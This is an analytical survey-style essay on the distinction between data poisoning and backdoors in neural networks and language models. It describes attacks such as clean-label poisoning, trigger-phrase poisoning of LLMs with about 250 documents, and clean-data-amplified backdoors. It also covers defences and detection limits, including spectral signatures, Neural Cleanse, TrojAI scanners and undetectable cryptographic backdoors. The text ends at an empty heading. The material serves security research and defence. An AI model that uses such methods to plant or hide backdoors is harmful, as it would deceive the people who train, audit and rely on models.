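The three positions are hard to reconcile because "poisoning" refers to an attack on training data, while "backdoor" refers to a property of the model. An investigator could establish poisoning from a complete record of the data alone, but would need only the model and the trigger to demonstrate a backdoor. Many backdoors areற created by poisoning, but attackers can also create them in other ways, and some poisoning has other aims.

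Researchers have distinguished backdoors from the methods of inserting them for nearly as long as the attack has existed. In 2017 Chen and colleagues used "backdoor attack" for the goal of creating a backdoor in a learning system, and "backdoor poisoning attack" for achieving that goal by adding false examples to the training data. They noted that there were several other ways to achieve it. Reese and colleagues make the same distinction in 2026. They define a trojan by how the network behaves when its input contains a trigger, and list data poisoning, weight poisoning and changes to the architecture as ways of inserting one.

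Since the questions are independent, there are four possible combinations, and researchers have published attacks of each kind:

| | The model misbehaves when a trigger is present | The model misbehaves without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **The attacker alters the training data** | An insider adds pictures of strangers in glasses, and the system then takes anyone in those glasses for a chosen employee | Poison Frogs: altered training pictures make the network misclassify one chosen picture |
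| **The attacker leaves the training data alone** | Rakin and colleagues flip 84 bits of the stored weights, and the classifier then responds to a trigger | A participant in federated learning submits manipulated weight changes, and the shared model gets chosen inputs wrong |

Data poisoning and backdoors overlap, but neither category contains the other. People who classify backdoors as a kind of poisoning are thinking mostly about the overlap, which is understandable because most of the literature covers backdoors planted through poisoned data. Li and colleagues call poisoned examples the most straightforward and widely adopted way to plant a backdoor, and Reese and colleagues say that data poisoning is the most common method in published attacks.

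The bottom-right example comes from Bhagoji and colleagues. Goldblum and colleagues describe it as model poisoning because the participant manipulates the updates and need not change any data or labels. If "poisoning" were widened to include this cell and the one beside it, the term would cover the whole grid. Backdoors would then be a kind of poisoning by definition, and the term would no longer distinguish the rows.

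The boundary between the columns is less firm than the one between the rows. Li and colleagues call the same work by Bhagoji and colleagues a "model-poisoning backdoor attack", so two surveys from the same year place it in different columns. Fendley and colleagues remove the boundary. They represent a trigger as a function T that turns an ordinary input x into a triggered one, T(x). They give an attack without a trigger an "identity trigger", T(x) = x, which leaves the input unchanged, so every poisoning attack counts as having a trigger.

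Allowing an identity trigger, which leaves the input unchanged, lets Fendley and colleagues compare all the attacks on the same measures, such as success rate, clean performance and persistence, while still recording which ones require a change to the input. But it can also change how familiar attacks are classified. An attack on reviews that name Ed Wood has an ordinary trigger in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's terms, the director's name. Under Fendley and colleagues' scheme, it would have an identity trigger when the model is in use, because nobody modifies the review, and the name would instead define the set of inputs under attack. Both descriptions are accurate, but they would lead to different counts of backdoors.

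### What writers do now

Recent works classify backdoors differently depending on their subject. Most surveys of poisoning, or of attacks in general, classify backdoors as a kind of poisoning. Fendley and colleagues, Xu and Parhi, and *Securing AI Systems* do this, as does *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), which treats backdoors as poisoning attacks on integrity. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) does the same in a section that assumes the attacker has access to the training set. It describes data poisoning as ranging from flipped labels, which lower overall performance, to backdoors, which preserve clean accuracy.

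Works specifically about backdoors tend to define them by behaviour and treat poisoning as one way of planting them, as Reese and colleagues and the 2025 computer vision survey do. *IU* divides existing backdoor attacks into data poisoning and model poisoning, while *BadTemplate* divides them into training-time and testing-time attacks. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) is the clearest, saying that attackers commonly introduce backdoors by poisoning some of the training data, but may also control the training procedure or modify a pretrained model directly.

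Two other surveys use a joint heading, "Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks", and neither follows its own description of the attacks. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) says that both kinds manipulate training data, but it includes an attack that requires no training and instead targets a database that a language model consults when answering questions. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) says that data poisoning causes malicious behaviour on ordinary inputs, while a backdoor causes it when a trigger is present. Yet its introduction to the same section says that poisoning-based attacks plant behaviours that specific triggers or contexts activate. An older survey, *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022), is more careful. It reserves "poisoning" for attacks without triggers but acknowledges that the word generally covers both.

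Five of these thirteen works from 2025 and 2026 classify backdoors as a kind of poisoning, and five treat poisoning as one way to create a backdoor. Two use the joint heading. The thirteenth, *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025), uses "backdoor attacks" and "data poisoning attacks" as synonyms. Thirteen works are too few to show how the whole field uses the terms, but they give little support to the strict separation of 2020, in which poisoning meant ruining a model's accuracy and backdoors were a separate category.

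## Cases that test the line between backdoors, poisoning and evasion

An attack that puts stickers on training examples and gives them false labels is easy to classify, because its method is data poisoning and its result is a backdoor. Classification is harder when there is no sticker or when the model's owner planted the trigger.

### One unmodified picture

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. She cannot edit the competitor's message, which rules out both an adversarial example and a trigger, but she can email people whose mail ends up in the filter's training data.

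Their experiments used pictures. The attacker picks a target picture t and a base picture b from the class that t should wrongly end up in, then computes a poisoned picture p:

p = the x that minimizes ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of numbers that the network's second-to-last layer produces for x. The first term makes p resemble the target in that layer, the second keeps p looking like b to a person, and β sets the balance between them. When the network learns to put p in b's class, it tends to put the target there too, because the two produce similar numbers in that layer.

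In the main test, Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each and one poisoned picture. They ran this 1,099 times with a different target each time, and the attack worked every time. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. They warn that a 100% success rate is not typical. The last layer had more weights (2,048) than training pictures (1,801), so it could fit every picture exactly, including the poisoned one.

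A single poisoned picture failed when every layer was retrained, because the early layers learned to tell it from the target. Shafahi and colleagues then blended a faint copy of the target into 50 poisoned pictures, and about 60% of their attempts to make the network classify a bird as a dog succeeded. Cinà and colleagues' remark that the attack fails under full retraining is therefore true only of the simplest version. *MetaPoison* (2020) later demonstrated poisoning with correctly labelled pictures against networks trained from scratch.

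This attack works by data poisoning, but it does not create a backdoor, because there is no trigger. Shafahi and colleagues mostly agree. They complain that backdoors share a weakness with evasion, since both need an altered input. Yet they also write that the target gains a "backdoor" into the wrong class, by which they seem to mean only that the model assigns it to that class.

### A whole subgroup

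*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on a group of natural inputs instead of a single one. The attacker chooses a filter function F, which returns 1 for members of the group and 0 for everything else. The attacker wants high target damage, which is the rise in the error rate where F(x) = 1, and low collateral damage, which is the rise where F(x) = 0. This is the kind of attack Shafahi and colleagues studied if F selects a single input, and an availability attack if F selects every input.

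The attacker cannot see the training set and can only add to it, but has a separate sample of similar data. In the simplest method, the attacker takes examples of the target group from that sample, mislabels them and adds them to the training set. Jagielski and colleagues identified groups either from annotations, such as age and race, or by using an algorithm to sort a network's internal representations into 100 clusters.

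On CIFAR-10, 126 false examples, equal to about 0.5% of the 25,000 training images, raised the error on the worst-hit cluster by 74 points. Across the five worst-hit clusters, error rose by an average of 61.6 points, and collateral damage averaged 1.3 points. These are the worst results out of many clusters, so they describe an attacker who can choose a vulnerable group. Film reviews were harder to attack. With as many false examples as real ones, error on the ten worst-hit groups rose by an average of 8 points.

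One attack targeted an annotated group, Black women who had finished high school, in a model that predicts income from census data. It added twice as many false examples as the group had real ones, and the model's accuracy for the group fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

This attack is again data poisoning if classified by its method. Its result is harder to classify because F is the same kind of function as P, which tests for a trigger in *BadNets*, and Gu and colleagues also count any wrong label as success. An attack on a small enough group can therefore meet both of their conditions for a backdoor, including good accuracy on the user's validation set.

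Jagielski and colleagues nevertheless keep the two apart, because a backdoor attacker has to modify inputs when the model is in use. This distinction seems right, except that it should depend on whether somebody could move an input into the group without changing its correct answer. An attacker can put a sticker on a stop sign and it is still a stop sign, but can't turn a 30-year-old into a 60-year-old to set off an error in a face classifier. A rule that covers future inputs is therefore a trigger only if the attacker can also make inputs fit it.

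*Fragile Giants* (2024) arranges these attacks differently. It calls backdoors a prominent example of targeted attacks and places subgroup attacks between targeted and availability attacks. That ranks backdoors as narrower than attacks confined to one group, even though a backdoor triggered by a sticker can affect any sign that has one.

### Paint and universal patterns

A car's colour can be added, like a sticker, or already be present, like an age group. In the federated learning attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the shared model labelled green cars as birds. This was model poisoning by method, because the attack submitted corrupted weights, but its result fits more than one category. If someone repaints a car green to fool the classifier, the colour is a trigger. Cars that were already green are like Jagielski and colleagues' subgroups, since the classifier mislabels them whether or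 not an attacker is present.

The classification also depends on whether the model learned a backdoor triggered by a car's green colour or memorized particular photographs. Jagielski and colleagues describe the target as a specific set of images, and say that Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not test the attack on other green cars. If that reading is right, the experiment does not show which of the two the model learned.

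Universal adversarial patterns are hard to classify because they work like triggers although nobody planted them. An ordinary adversarial example is made for one input, but a universal pattern fools a network on many. Goldblum and colleagues cite work on these patterns by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and acknowledge that the patterns can in principle carry over to other networks. They still see a difference in kind, since a backdoor attacker aims for a trigger that works on any input and in any model trained on the poisoned data. In their lecture notes *Poisoning attacks* (2021), Severi and Oprea base the contrast on effort, since a backdoor takes a lot of effort to plant but the same pattern then works on any sign.

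A universal pattern is evasion when attacks are classified by means, because the attacker altered only inputs, but its effect looks like a backdoor's to anyone who has only the finished network. The definition in *BadNets* excludes a pattern only if it also fools θ\*, the honestly trained weights. But honest training starts from random weights and can produce many different networks, and a pattern might fool only some of them. The definition does not specify which one to use for the comparison.

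*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) offers other ways to tell a backdoor from a natural weakness. Its backdoor works only for someone who holds a secret key, whereas anyone might find and exploit a natural weakness. The backdoor also requires a much smaller change to the input, about d^ε for some small ε, compared with about √d for a natural adversarial example, where d is the size of the input. If d is 10,000 and ε is 0.1, these are roughly 2.5 and 100, ignoring constants.

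These differences are real, but they are specific to a cryptographic backdoor. A yellow Post-it note needs no key, and anyone who learns about it can use it. The same paper also describes a backdoor that the trainer plants by manipulating the random numbers used in training, even if somebody verifies that training followed the prescribed procedure. That attack would need a new entry in a classification by means but not in a classification by result.

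### Watermarks

In 2017, *Neural Trojans* borrowed an idea from watermarking. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) did the reverse in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* and built a watermark out of a backdoor. It was meant for a company that sells a trained network and later suspects that somebody is distributing copies.

The owner collects 100 abstract images, gives each a random label and trains the network on them along with the normal data. Before releasing the network, the owner publishes a commitment that hides the images and labels but prevents the owner from changing them later. In a dispute, the owner reveals them and runs the images through the suspect network. If it gives the committed labels, it is almost certainly a copy, because an unrelated network would match them only by luck.

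On CIFAR-10, watermarked networks gave the chosen label to all of the abstract images, compared with 7% for a network without the watermark. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 93.4% without the watermark and 93.8% with a watermark trained in from the start. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 73.7%. The watermark largely survived when Adi and colleagues fine-tuned these networks as a thief might. A watermark added to an already trained network was easier to remove, at least on CIFAR-100.

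Adi and colleagues' method resembles data poisoning in its technique, and they say the version that trains the network from scratch is related to it. But the owner is adding oddly labelled examples to their own data, so it would be strange to call that data corrupted. Adi and colleagues call the result a backdoor, which they formally define as a set T of inputs together with a wrong label for each. The network must be right on nearly everything outside T and give the chosen labels on nearly everything inside it.

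This definition is loose in two places. First, T can be a plain list, as it is in the watermark, so a backdoor does not need a trigger that someone could add to a new image. A network that misclassifies one chosen picture would then also have a backdoor, with a T of size one, although Adi and colleagues set a minimum size for the "strong" backdoors in their proofs. Second, the labels are "wrong" only in a technical sense, because an abstract picture has no correct label among the ten classes and any label counts as wrong. The watermark is therefore a weak example of a backdoor when judged by its results, since it does not extend to new inputs or make the network err on any picture that has a right answer.

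Watermarks and backdoor attacks differ most obviously in who benefits. The owner of a watermarked network wants the hidden behaviour to survive fine-tuning for the same reason an attacker does, and the thief is the one trying to remove it. A customer who bought the network without being told about the watermark might reasonably see it as an attack. Anyone who wants to exclude watermarks from the class of attacks has to appeal to the intent of the person who planted them.

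### Hats, tennis balls and intent

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that the data alone cannot reveal whether a feature is a planted backdoor or occurs naturally. In one experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained classifier more likely to predict "cat". The altered pictures looked somewhat artificial, but Khaddaj and colleagues point out that better editing could make them look like ordinary, correctly labelled photos of cats wearing hats.

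Khaddaj and colleagues give another example, in which the training data is unchanged. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and pasting a small tennis ball into a picture can make an ordinary classifier label it "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to pictures made a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to label them "deer". They conclude that pasting in the tennis ball would be a backdoor attack by most definitions.

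If a tennis ball already makes an unaltered network give the attacker's answer, this would be a backdoor under a definition that requires only that answer on triggered inputs and roughly unchanged performance on clean ones. The tennis ball produces the answer, and performance cannot change because the attacker has altered nothing. *BadNets* excludes this case, but only because it compares the network with an honestly trained one, which makes the same mistake.

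In their general argument, a trigger is a feature, meaning any property that an input either has or lacks. "Contains cat ears" is a feature, and so is "contains a red square". Without some assumption about what natural pictures are like, nothing in the data shows which feature was planted. For other kinds of data, statisticians who study poisoning often assume that the clean part follows a known type of distribution, such as a bell curve, and look for points that do not fit, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

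Khaddaj and colleagues therefore propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be a model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly k training examples contain it. The feature's strength is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example changes the model. They tested eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, and the assumption appeared to hold in seven. In the eighth, which had many poisoned pictures, adding more made no difference, probably because the model had already learned the trigger. Training on smaller samples of the same data brought the effect back.

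They defend the assumption by pointing out that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to care more about the planted one. This defines a backdoor entirely by its result, which makes sense for someone whose only worry is that people can fool the classifier, but less so for an investigator who wants to know whether a supplier cheated.

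Because the category is defined by intent, tests of the data or the model can't always show whether someone planted a backdoor. Suppose a photographer who likes cats in hats uploads a thousand pictures of them, and an attacker uploads the same thousand. The datasets are identical, and identical training gives identical models, but only the attacker has planted a backdoor. An investigator would need other evidence, such as records of who supplied the pictures and why.

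Classifying an attack as poisoning can also require a claim about intent. An auditor can often identify corrupted training data when the labels are false. But each of the attacker's pictures of a cat in a hat is a fair picture with the right label, so calling the upload poisoning depends on why the attacker made it.

Intent can still be useful for describing attackers. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument also has limits. It rests on a few examples and on the lack of any good description of natural images, and it concerns a defender who has only the data and makes no assumptions. Real defenders usually know something more, even if it is only where the data came from.

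### A fixed number of documents

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, and an attacker can realistically place only a little of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attack needs. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size normally got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

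Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, each on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. This was meant to make the model write normally until it encountered the trigger and then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

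The same pattern appeared with other behaviours. A partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and two finished chat models learned to answer harmful requests through fine-tuning. In one of the chat models, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

This case fits both definitions easily. The attacker poisons data to create a backdoor, and Souly and colleagues call backdoor poisoning a subclass of data poisoning. The case is harder to reconcile with the older practice of measuring an attacker's strength by the share of the training data they control. By that measure, the attack on the largest model was about 20 times weaker than the attack on the smallest, but it worked just as well.

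A likely reason is that the trigger never appears in the clean text, so nothing there contradicts the poisoned examples. An attacker who poisons a subgroup has to compete with clean examples from the same group, which is why Jagielski and colleagues measured the number of poisoned examples relative to the group's size. If this is right, it is a practical reason to treat backdoors separately from other poisoning. But Souly and colleagues did not test poisoning without a trigger, so their results do not establish that the two differ in this way.

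The result also does not show that 250 documents can backdoor any model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and harder ones may need more examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

### Harmless alone, harmful in a mixture

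Clean data made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases where the backdoor depended on clean data.

Researchers told a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers, so the data contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these exchanges, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar exchanges in which the ordinary model had continued lists for other users or with no user named. The model trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

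Longer training did not explain the German. Training on only the 5,000 poisoned exchanges for as many steps as the mixture needed still produced none, and using 20 times as many poisoned exchanges without clean ones produced at most 4%. The name was essential, because when Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the data, the German disappeared in all nine set-ups they tried.

Other experiments, which did not rely on traits passing from one model to another through numbers, gave similar results:

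| Poisoned examples | Trigger | Behaviour measured | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated bird names from an 1838 book | The name Michael | Answers in the manner of the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a marking scheme | An instruction to do just that | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | The white patch | Other digits with the patch read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

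In the last row, the patch almost always made the network read digits 0 to 4 as 7, even without the clean data. So the poisoned data had already created a backdoor, and the clean data extended it to digits the attacker had never touched. The language experiments are better evidence that clean data can create a backdoor where there was none.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so training cannot tell which of them goes with German. It mostly credits the task, which is the larger part of the input, and the effect then does not appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples have the task without the German, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. The share of the trait that appears when somebody uses the trigger in conversation is

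L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, from 0 to 1, measures how similar the clean tasks are to the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent training's resistance to crediting the task and the trigger, and a is much smaller. With the values they use for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching examples. They chose the constants by hand, so the good fit to the German result is not independent support. The model also fails to explain why one of their language models learned German from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data at all.

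The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Each of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents starts with normal text and turns to gibberish only after the trigger, so it includes text both with and without the trigger. Their fine-tuning sets for harmful requests always contained equal numbers of requests with and without the trigger, and a refusal followed each request without it. They never trained on poisoned examples alone, so they could not have seen the effect that Clarke and colleagues describe.

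The German experiment is easy to classify by result, because the model trained on the mixture has a backdoor and the model trained on the 5,000 exchanges alone does not. It is harder to classify by means, because the same exchanges had no effect in one training set and produced a backdoor in another. A person who read them would find only numbers, and whether they count as poison depends on data that somebody else may add later. These experiments fine-tuned small models on data built for the purpose, so how often this happens in practice is an open question.

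A developer could also plant a backdoor by accident while trying to make a model safer. The instruction in the table's second row is an "inoculation prompt", which developers use to ask openly for the bad behaviour during training, in the hope that the model will link it to the request and behave well otherwise. Clarke and colleagues warn that the prompt could itself become a trigger if it appears with the bad examples but not with similar clean ones.

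## Do backdoors need defences of their own?

A company that has protected itself against data poisoning may still be exposed to backdoors. This is the best practical reason to list the two separately, and there is some evidence for it. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) tried then-recent poisoning defences on training data that contained a backdoor, and found that they could not reliably pick out the poisoned examples.

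The evidence is thin, however. Tran and colleagues mention the test in one sentence, without figures, and the defences they tried were meant for attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy. They then built a defence that did work, using tools from the same branch of statistics. That defence requires the training data, though, and many users have only the finished model.

### Checking the training data

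Spectral signatures are for a defender who trains a network on examples from somebody else. Suppose an attacker adds a grey pixel to pictures of planes and labels them as birds. The pixel is an excellent clue to the label, so training amplifies it. In the network's later layers, the false birds end up looking different from the real ones, even if the difference is hard to see in the pictures. The defender can then find them in five steps:

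1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, record R(x), the list of numbers that a late layer produces for each picture x, and calculate the class average R̄.
3. Find v, the direction in which these lists vary most.
4. Give each picture the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², which measures how far it lies from the average in that direction.
5. Discard the pictures with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch.

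The defender has to guess the largest number of poisoned pictures a class might contain, then discard 1.5 times that number from every class. With ten classes and a guess of 250, the defender discards 3,750 pictures, most of them not poisoned.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where each μ is a group's average representation, σ² is a limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the squared distance between the averages must be at least 60σ². This condition guarantees success, but the method can also work without it.

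The tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class. The method removed every poisoned picture in nine of the 16 attacks in the main table. In the worst case it missed 57 of 250 poisoned pictures, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining. A network trained on clean data gave the attacker's label 1.2% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 92% and 93%.

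In the same year, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed grouping the examples by the activations they produce in the network. Researchers still use spectral signatures, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models that process program code. But *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that spectral signatures missed most of the poisoned pictures in a different kind of attack.

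The procedure requires the training examples and enough computing power to train a new network, and someone who has only downloaded a model usually has neither. Even a complete dataset from the publisher would not expose a handcrafted backdoor.

### Searching the finished model

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the defender has the model and some correctly labelled examples. A small pattern is enough to make a network with a backdoor classify any picture as the attacker's chosen class, while getting the same result for another class should take a much larger pattern.

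They describe a possible trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask m, which determines how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class t, the defender searches for the m and Δ that minimize

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over the clean pictures. The first term is small when the altered pictures end up in class t. The second penalizes large patterns, since |m| is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The search adjusts λ so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the pictures.

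The defender now has one pattern per class and looks for one that is suspiciously small. The test uses the median size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that middle value:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Suppose the median pattern covers 60 pixels and the MAD is 8. A class whose pattern covers only 15 pixels has an index of 3.8. Wang and colleagues treat a class as infected if its pattern is unusually small and its index is above 2.

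Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks, four made by the method in *BadNets* and two by the Purdue group's method of altering a published model. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The test was less precise in identifying which class the attacker had chosen. In a network that recognised 1,283 people, it flagged the right person and 23 others. Wang and colleagues regard these extra results as useful warnings, because a small pattern can push pictures into those classes too. That is reasonable if the user only wants to avoid being fooled, but accusing a supplier because of such results would be unfair.

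The search does not always recover the attacker's own trigger. For handwritten digits, it found 12 of the trigger's 16 pixels, in the right corner. For one of the altered face networks, it found a pattern about a tenth the size of the original and in a different place. Checking all 1,283 people took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut.

Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such searches assume a fixed pattern in the input and so miss triggers like a change in a picture's overall style.

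Other early work tried to remove backdoors without finding the trigger. Fine-pruning, which Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg proposed in 2018, deletes neurons that contribute little on ordinary inputs, because backdoors often rely on them, and then fine-tunes the remaining network. Wang and colleagues found that it quickly damaged the accuracy of their traffic sign network. Fine-pruning also cannot show whether a network had a backdoor.

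### What TrojAI found

IARPA's TrojAI programme began a trojan-detection contest in 2020. Research teams wrote programs that estimated the probability that a trained model contained a trojan. NIST ran the programs on hidden models, using machines with no internet access, so that nobody could examine the models by hand.

According to Reese and colleagues, the organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The rounds began with image classifiers and later covered text classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Teams received 1,000 example models in the first round, but only two in one of the last rounds.

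The two dominant approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it worked best on small models, particularly when the defender had similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion, the approach behind *Neural Cleanse*, takes much more computation but was arguably more successful.

Teams from Purdue and the University of Massachusetts adapted trigger inversion to language models by searching for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. When a model has learned to give one fixed response, each word of it makes the next very likely. The detector tries different first words after ordinary prompts and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability. In one language-model round it scored 1.00 on ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. ROC-AUC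 is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.

This is hard to reconcile with the executive summary of the same report, which calls large language models "a Security Crisis" and says they make traditional detection methods obsolete. But the perfect score came from only 12 test models, whose trojans used fixed phrases. When the evaluators ran the four best teams' detectors on trojaned models that had not met the round's entry requirements, the worst result was close to guessing.

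Detectors also tended to work best on the round they were written for, and moving from images to text took a lot of extra work. Some of the programme's false alarms came from shortcuts that clean models learn, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". They also report that TrojAI's methods found no coordinated attack among the models tested from public repositories.

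From 2022 the programme also covered removal. It scored the results by

fidelity = (ASR_before − ASR_after)/ASR_before × accuracy_after/accuracy_before

where ASR is the attack success rate. Cutting ASR from 95% to 10% while accuracy falls from 90% to 81% gives a fidelity of about 0.81. In an image round, simple pruning scored 0.52, while a method from the research institute SRI that corrects the network's internal activations scored 0.97. SRI's method used 300 clean reference pictures and had learned from other trojaned networks. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

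### Scanning language models now

Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, doesn't need the trigger or the harmful response in advance. It has the model generate text freely, because the output may reproduce some of the poisoned examples the model memorised. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

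Thirteen clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would have about a one in four chance of getting all 13 right. On a hub with three million models, the same scanner would produce roughly 300,000 false alarms.

The memorised text may also fail to appear. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive writing about a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated passages was related to it.

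*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for reading triggers from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. The method's top-ranked candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. This is impressive, but both base models were small, and TrojAI's experience with weight analysis is a reason to wait for tests on larger models.

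A defender can also monitor the model in use to try to catch the backdoor as it acts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers read a model's internal activations and detected that it was about to misbehave, with an AUROC (the same measure as ROC-AUC) above 0.99. Some of these classifiers were trained on general examples that did not include the trigger.

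Finding the features that respond to a trigger does not necessarily make the backdoor easy to remove. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Many internal features responded reliably to the trigger, but turning them off rarely stopped the switch. Other features in the stream of numbers that passes from layer to layer could suppress it.

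### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not be enough. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a malicious trainer who keeps a secret key and can use it to change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.

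They prove two main results, which differ in what the tester can see and which models they cover:

| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester can see | Only the answers to inputs the tester submits | The weights, the architecture and the training data |
| Which models | Any classifier | Two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, or, for the other kind of network, a statistical problem called sparse PCA is |
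| What the trainer changes | Adds a check for a digital signature | Only the random numbers used in training |

The black-box backdoor responds to inputs that contain a valid signature, which only someone with the key can produce. A tester could submit inputs for years without triggering it. Someone who reads the network's description might notice the signature check, since Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it. But even that person could not efficiently find an input that the backdoored and original classifiers label differently.

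The white-box result is more alarming because an audit of the data and the algorithm would find nothing wrong, but the result covers far fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training, which deep networks normally go through a lot of. Their summary, that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible", is therefore too broad. The theorems rule out a test that catches every backdoor, but a particular backdoor may still be easy to find.

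Poisoned data seems to be a poor way to plant an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect this because of spectral signatures, and Kaneko (2026) proves a related result in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If the attacker's secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples, the model has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the attacker's model is wrong on at most 5% of triggered inputs and at most 5% of the rest, the defender's version will usually do as well.

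This distinguishes backdoors planted by poisoned labels from those planted through the weights or the random numbers, which Kaneko's proof does not cover. The difference has limited practical use, however, because a defender who does not yet suspect a backdoor has no labelled examples of its triggers. The theorem concerns reconstructing the rule and does not guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor.

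Some defences do not require finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one that averages the classifier's answers over slightly noisy copies of each input. It works if the noise is larger than the change the attacker makes, but too much noise makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### Records and signatures

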